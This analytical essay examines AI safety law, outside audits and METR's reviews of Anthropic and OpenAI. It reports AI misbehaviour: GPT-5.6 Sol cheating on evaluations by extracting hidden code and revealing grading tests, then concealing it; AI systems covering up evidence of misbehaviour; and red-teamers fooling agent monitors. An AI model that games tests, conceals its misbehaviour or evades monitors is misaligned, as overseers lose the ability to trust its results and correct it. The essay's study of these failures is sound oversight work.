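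If the framework instead says only that the company "may require additional approval where appropriate", the manager has done nothing wrong and the attorney general has no case. A company with a precise framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, although it is probably more careful. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Stelling and colleagues had found plenty of vague wording before the law existed, and the law gives companies another reason to keep it.

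Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

California's small fines make this weakness worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company saves $5 million by skipping a promised security measure and has a 10% chance of being caught. At California's maximum for a single violation, the expected fine is $100,000. Under the original $10 million maximum, it would have been $1 million, still less than the saving. Under the EU's rules, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so at the same 10% chance its expected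 fine would be up to €60 million. California's fine alone would not deter a company of that size, although an investigation also takes up a company's time and damages its reputation, and fines for repeated violations add up.

The objection that companies set their own standards is therefore mostly right about security. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to provide weaker protection than it promises, but it doesn't stop a company from promising weak protection. A law could set a minimum without prescribing every control, for instance by making companies name the attackers they intend to stop, as the European Code does.

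California may move in this direction. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could compromise other organisations' systems, and wants stronger protections to stop models from getting round a company's internal security. Both proposals respond to what went wrong at Hugging Face, but neither would require a company to tell the state if a person stole its weights.

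## What outside reviewers can establish

SB 53 lets the state fine a company for misleading the public about its safety, but someone first has to discover that a statement is false. The public has little to check a published test score against, because the score rarely comes with the exact conditions of the test and readers can't tell whether the company left out worse results. An outside reviewer who can see the company's records has a much better chance of finding a false statement, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audits as well as publication.

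Most outside assessments still use only public information and public products. Companies that share more usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence when the reviewers work, what they examine and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, breaches of information security, and social effects such as addiction. For each, the auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

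They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model could pass every test while its weights were stored on a badly protected server or staff ran a copy without filters. Companies change their systems all the time, so each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and expire when they stop being true.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on a company's answers deserves less confidence than one in which the auditors can check those answers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits at the higher levels take longer and require more access.

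| Level | Access | What an audit can find | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of a particular system; information mostly supplied by the company | Dangerous abilities; errors in the company's reasoning | Problems elsewhere in the company; false answers | Roughly $300,000 to $600,000; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; fewer statements taken on trust | Weaknesses in how the company manages risk overall | Deception by a company that prepares for the audit | $1 million or more; a near-term goal |
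| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Most serious mistakes and some deception | Well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to confirm the important facts without trusting the company | Any deception large enough to change the conclusion | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. Even a $1 million audit costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions needed to develop a leading model, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Qualified auditors are scarce, and companies have to be willing to give them access.

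Auditors can find a mistake much more easily than a deliberate deception. A company that doesn't know it has made a mistake will often hand over the evidence of it, while one that wants to deceive its auditors will choose more carefully what to show them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, of which 10 are damaging. Auditors who pick 50 records at random have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the damaging ones, and with 250 records the chance rises to about 94%. If the company picks the records, the auditors could read 990 of them without seeing a damaging one. Random selection doesn't help if the company has deleted the damaging records, so the auditors also need a way to confirm that the set is complete.

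A company's AI systems might deceive reviewers even if its managers are honest. In an October 2026 entry, METR's *Updates* warn that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommend protecting the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. Without that protection, a company could unknowingly give its auditors logs that its own agents had falsified.

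Audits can also turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such oversight, the public would have to trust the auditors much as it now has to trust the companies.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

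METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what reviewers can achieve with access but no power to compel answers. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. METR separately assesses whether Anthropic presents enough evidence, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the conclusion is right, and it often reaches different answers to these questions.

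In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data or copying itself to outside computers.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its argument depended on. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents. Anthropic's answers to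 the list remain confidential.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low. They disagreed mainly about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic thought Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought the model could in theory pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without the tests revealing it. The reviewers considered this unlikely and not very dangerous in a model this limited.

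Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, even though some of the 12 were new. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers what kind of confidential evidence it had shared about the differences between models.

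The next of these reviews covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had more doubts about Anthropic's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026 after about three weeks' work, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections:

- **Behaviour:** Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios, which the model might recognise as tests. Opus 4.6 had also cheated on METR's tasks and shown other bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, so there might be more.
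- **Ability:** Anthropic had little evidence that the model was too weak to carry out serious sabotage. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's reviewers said they would have been less confident in their conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, so a similar review of such a model would have to rely more on tests and the company's own claims.

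The reviewers also learned things in private that affected their confidence. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power, and it told them that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff had then looked at those tasks and found nothing that seemed worse than the rest. Anthropic also said that one of its tests of secret misbehaviour was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws.

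METR judged all five redactions in this report broadly justified, though it thought one label was incomplete and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage. Anthropic revised the report again, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections.

### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR examined the survey more closely in its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

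METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer in Anthropic's employee survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Even a unanimous "Unlikely" would therefore have been poor evidence that the risk was very low. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, which may have encouraged cautious staff to give the convenient answer.

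Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The reviewers saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though they had only summaries of the conversations.

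The discovery of the miscounted answer shows what a review at AAL-1 can do. The public could not have found the error, and the reviewers found it because Anthropic answered their questions honestly. Anthropic could probably have hidden it with a false summary.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but thought the report had failed to prove it. If METR had relied only on the published evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

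METR also objected that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. AI might run all the experiments while people chose the research direction, which could speed up progress enormously without replacing the researchers. By November this had begun to happen.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. On 5 November it published its review of the automated research section and a much deeper investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic shared data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff.

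METR's estimate of a doubled pace applied to tasks that are easy to score, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but this share is very uncertain. People still led most of the research, with AI as an assistant.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a factor of two matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and plans to have made its models harder to steal by then. METR's range includes two but also much lower figures, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic was right to say in August that it had not reached the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's review called this only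 plausible.

METR's access clearly affected what it could establish. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up in the system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Access to both the public and private versions of the August report also allowed METR to compare them. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

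But outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the data and changed their minds several times about what might slow progress. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these possible obstacles, so readers can't form their own view of them.

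There are still some reasons to take the estimate seriously. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they seem to have been sceptical until they saw the evidence. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He had an interest in playing down a result that brought the company closer to its threshold, though a claim of rapid progress might also please investors just before Anthropic's planned stock market debut.

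It is too early to say how much this review will change. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. The earlier reviews led mainly to corrections to the reports' text. A change in how Anthropic protects its models would matter more.

Nobody appears to have reviewed the August report as a whole. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review but had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report. METR's expertise also limits what it can cover. For example, it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

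### When a model outgrows the test

In June 2026 METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, as well as a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its claims.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The evaluators give the model software tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

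GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
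|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

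Suppose, for example, that a test has only four tasks that would each take a person about 40 hours. The model solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on two. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators exclude those attempts and 75% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would therefore be below, at or above 40 hours, depending on how the evaluators treated the two attempts.

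Weaker models are easier to evaluate because they fail many of the longer tasks outright, which gives evaluators plenty of data on both sides of the 50% point. A model near the limit of the test passes or cheats on most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few difficult ones. Cheating was already a problem with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate for that model was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after people checked for cheating. That correction was large, but much smaller than the spread for GPT-5.6 Sol.

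Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to build and check. Counting cheating correctly would not solve every problem either. OpenAI reports that Britain's AISI gave models ten times as many tokens on simulated cyberattacks. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A test that stops at that budget finds only a minimum for what the model can do, and a determined attacker might use more tokens.

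A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, told GPT-5.5 that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison cases, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. The correct answers are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test.

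METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable when the main test fails, but it makes the reviewers more dependent on the company they are reviewing.

METR took a surprisingly positive view of the model's bad behaviour. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and concealment and told METR about them, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous behaviour too. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says ordinary testing before release can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to the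 company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR said the teams had checked only for confidential information and that their review had not changed any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic had a general veto over the March and May reviews.

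### Reviewing four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them.

METR combined its own tests with the companies' accounts of incidents and monitoring. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down.

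The redactions mattered much less than in the November investigation of Anthropic. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing else from the public version that was important to its conclusions. METR also thinks periodic reviews like this one are a more promising way to assess misalignment than examining each model at its release. Comparing several companies also makes it easier for reviewers to recognise unusually weak monitoring at one of them. But the companies took part voluntarily, so a developer with something serious to hide could have declined.

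Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026. The table's placements are judgements based on their definitions, not METR's own ratings.

| Review | Approximate level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | AAL-1 | Examined one argument at a time, using documents and answers supplied by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | AAL-1 | Tested one model and relied on OpenAI for some other evidence |
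| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Covered internal use at four companies, but only one kind of risk |
| Investigation of Anthropic, November 2026 | Close to AAL-2 on one subject | Eleven weeks with sensitive data and staff, but no audit of the whole company |

METR's access has improved quickly, but none of these reviews could have ruled out a determined deception. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. This could help because they might come across evidence that nobody had selected for them.

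### Who has checked the security?

Outsiders have checked information security much less thoroughly than the models. The most useful public tests concern systems that monitor agents for misbehavior. In the three-week test at Anthropic, METR's David Rein played a hostile AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also had access to his notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. This matters because current models have to write out their reasoning to do difficult tasks, so METR thought these models would find it very hard to repeat what he did.

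In October 2026, employees of METR and Redwood Research reported on a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which also found new vulnerabilities. The flaws at both companies suggest that internal teams miss things that outside testers notice. But these tests provide little evidence about whether a spy could steal the model weights, because they mainly covered defences against a company's own AI agents.

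METR came closest to addressing weight security in its March review. Anthropic had argued that its weights had some protection against insiders and that it would not give Claude more access than a single employee has. METR mostly agreed, but noted that a model could look for weaknesses across far more of the company's systems than any one person could, and might require different defences. METR dropped the point after Anthropic revised the report. It was commenting on Anthropic's argument and did not test the protections.

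OpenAI's security certificates and the outside reviews of Anthropic's compliance don't show how well the companies protect their model weights. No public review appears to have established which RAND security level any frontier developer meets, or to have reported the results of a serious attempt to copy a developer's weights.

Security would be a good subject for a confidential audit, because an auditor could report the results without describing the defences. For example, the auditor could report that a skilled team with an employee's login had failed to copy the weights in three months. This would still provide little evidence about whether the defences could stop the strongest states.

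The auditor would also become a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later searched its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, so that attackers would find less of value on the auditor's systems.

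## Independence, access and publication rights of reviewers

A company that arranges its own outside review can pick a friendly reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees and keep an embarrassing report private. The public then learns little more than the company would have said about itself. How much more readers can trust a reviewer's verdict than the company's own depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, who can block publication and what happens after a bad finding.

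Company control over publication is especially harmful because readers can't see what is missing. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models and find serious problems in 20. If they publish everything, 80% of the reports are favourable. If companies block 15 of the 20 unfavourable reports, 94% of the published ones are favourable, even though each may be honest. If reviewers can at least announce that a company blocked a report, the company gains much less by blocking it, because readers can treat the announcement as a warning.

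A veto may also lead reviewers to soften a report in advance, though it doesn't always. Anthropic still held a veto when METR published the view that the company's February evidence did not adequately support its conclusion.

A reviewer with the right to publish still cannot make the company fix anything. Managers decide how to respond to a bad finding unless the board, a regulator or public pressure forces them to act. They may also get time to act before the finding is published. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings before publication among them. Such a delay makes good sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a finding that managers have misjudged a risk, because then it mostly protects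 the managers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

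A week later, Anthropic announced a three-tier system. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may dispute the redactions publicly |
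| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

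According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This may be the most valuable term, because staff might mention in conversation a problem that nobody has written down and that reviewers would not know to ask about in a formal request.

The new terms are a large improvement on Anthropic's earlier general veto. But even a narrow right to redact could cover a lot of evidence, and Anthropic redacted heavily in the November investigation, which began before these terms. The right to dispute a redaction lets METR tell readers that something important is missing, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of what the missing material means.

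The first tier is much weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore block publication of a review of one of the most serious dangers it reports on. The company says it reserves this right for new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a working relationship. A right to comment on drafts would correct honest mistakes just as well. Anthropic will also consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

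### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose three research organisations that test AI models (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; interviews only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
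| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a further test of monitoring is planned | Less extensive than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

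The announcement also covers assessment protocols, including a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. Depending on the task, assessors may get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

Under terms Apollo has disclosed, six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed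 not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redaction affects the reader's ability to judge the conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

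Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish it, but if the logs fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo could not settle a question, but not that the monitor had been off.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements don't provide it. He welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards full access.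 He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles ordinary contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

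In many cases OpenAI must also approve the individual members of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the assessment terms are publicly documented.

Mowshowitz seems right about the pledge. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to ask a colleague what went wrong last week. Still, a narrow assessment can answer the question it was designed for well. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which is OpenAI's largest, so it could find something important there. But METR can't pursue evidence that leads to another part of the company.

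### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Both men linked their dismissals to these contacts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that someone told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had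 leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gives a different account. It said that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that it remained committed to outside evaluators, and that it agreed with the recommendations the researchers made after leaving (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

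The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. Even if OpenAI was fully justified, an employee who is unsure what they may discuss will probably tell an outside evaluator less. Clear written rules would help. So would legal protection, since SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover reports to a private evaluator.

### Can six people examine a company?

Anthropic gives six independent researchers employee-level access and compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of experience. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume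 of documents an employee faces.

How much this matters depends on the problem they are looking for. Suppose the six can read 2% of the company's internal documents, chosen at random. If 200 documents mention a problem, they have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If only ten do, the chance is 18%. A small team can therefore learn a lot about how a company normally behaves, but would probably miss an isolated incident or something a few people were hiding. Tips from employees would improve the odds considerably.

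Reviewers can use AI to read more. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, but one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Companies would do better to follow Krell's suggestion and add reviewers as their models become more capable.

### Dependence on goodwill

A company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewers back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

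METR and Redwood were unusually candid in saying that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Their motive was respectable, because a harsher report might have led to fewer investigations later. But a reader who wants to know how bad the incident was would prefer a report written without that concern.

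METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer can criticise a company without losing access. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. Expelling a well-known reviewer would also make a company look bad. However, this record covers only companies that chose to keep inviting METR, and a company can end an arrangement quietly by letting it expire.

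More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter saying that evaluators must at minimum control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. In October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reviewers disclose redactions and limits on their access. If every company accepted the same conditions, a reviewer would have less to fear from any one of them. Companies could still refuse to take part unless a law required them to.

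### A small and closely connected field

Few people understand how to train a frontier model, and most of them learned by working for a company that does it. The charity that METR grew out of received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose co-head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This doesn't prove that METR's judgements are biased, and its criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that they aren't. But a bank's auditor would have to disclose such connections, and might have to withdraw over some of them.

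Excluding everyone with connections to AI companies would leave too few qualified reviewers, so disclosure and cooling-off periods between jobs are more practical. The companies also worry that, in such a small field, evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

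Reviews would be less valuable if a colleague observed employees' conversations with reviewers, or if reviewers were barred from working with several companies at once. Employees are less likely to speak freely in front of an observer from their own company. If the bar applied to a whole organisation, METR could not examine and compare several companies at once, as it did for its Frontier Risk Report. A bar on individuals would do less harm, because one organisation could send different people to each company and keep their findings separate.

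### Who pays

Examiners paid by the companies they examine have failed in some famous cases. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and Enron collapsed the following year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks selling mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

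Defenders of the client-pays model can answer that most audits don't end like this. An auditor with many clients has a reputation to protect, and someone has to pay for the work. The defence is weaker in a new field with few possible clients, where losing one could cost a reviewer a large part of its income.

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by accepting no payment from the companies for its reviews. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. Companies therefore have less influence over METR through money than through access, but free use of their models is also valuable. When thieves stole one of METR's keys to public models, they used about $600,000 worth of free credits from the developer in three weeks.

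A central fund could pay reviewers instead, with money from a levy on developers, government or donors. An independent body could also assign reviewers, so that companies would not choose their own. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found good evidence for this combination in a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the reformed system, auditors were assigned at random, received fixed fees from a central pool and faced spot checks. They falsely reported far fewer factories as meeting the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is hiding its goals.

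Brundage and colleagues propose an auditor of auditors, which would address a different part of the problem. Their model is an American body that Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse. It inspects auditors and can punish them, but listed companies still select and pay their own auditors. A similar body for AI could catch careless or dishonest reviewers but would leave the financial incentive in place, so it would work best alongside a change in who pays.

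Government institutes such as Britain's AISI do not rely on AI companies for funding, but their access to models can depend on politics. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving AISI early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October 2026.

### What makes companies accept review

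No federal law requires American developers to undergo outside review. The closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but contains no method for carrying it out. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

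The accord has still had some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to it. But the commitment is so loose that a company can satisfy it with almost any outside review, including one where the company chose both the reviewer and the question.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which provides for yearly audits from 2028. When audits are compulsory, a company can't avoid scrutiny simply by inviting no reviewers, but it may still look for the least demanding auditor. Review also depends on the companies' consent for at least a year before the audits begin.

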